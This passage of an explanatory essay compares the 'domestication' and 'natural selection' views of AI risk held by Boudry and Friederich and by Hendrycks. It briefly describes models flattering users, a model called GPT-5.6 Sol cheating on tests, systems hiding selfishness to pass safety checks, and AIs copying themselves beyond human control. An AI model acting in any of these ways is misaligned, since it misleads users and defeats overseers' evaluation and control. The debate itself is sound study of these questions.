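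Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could choose AIs for how well they kill. Breeders also don't always get what they intended. Potato breeders sometimes produced poisonous plants because they didn't understand the genes they were selecting, and AI engineers likewise don't fully understand their networks.

Hendrycks could answer that commercial pressure will force companies to choose dangerous AIs even if nobody wants them. Boudry and Friederich reply that competition has often made technology safer. For example, airlines compete for passengers who care about safety, and flying has become much less dangerous. But they admit that AI is harder to regulate than aviation because it has so many uses and so many ways to go wrong.

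Hendrycks has a stronger case where buyers and engineers can't see what they are selecting. He notes that an AI can spread by only appearing useful. For example, users may reward flattery without noticing that the advice has become worse. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating shows that a model can similarly get a good test score without doing the task properly. A system might also pass safety tests because it had learned to hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich object that a system with a reason to hide selfishness must already be selfish, so the deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. That is a good objection to deliberate deception as an explanation, but a weaker one to Hendrycks's broader argument. If tests fail to detect some kinds of selfish behaviour, selection can favour those kinds without any system intending to deceive.

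For now, domestication seems the better comparison, because people still decide which models to train, release and retire. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral", or copy themselves and compete without human control. But they think that even then, intelligent AIs might design their own successors rather than leave the changes to blind selection.

If Hendrycks is right, a survival drive could spread among AIs that are already highly capable. That would be a serious danger, but it would not mean that the drive had made them intelligent.
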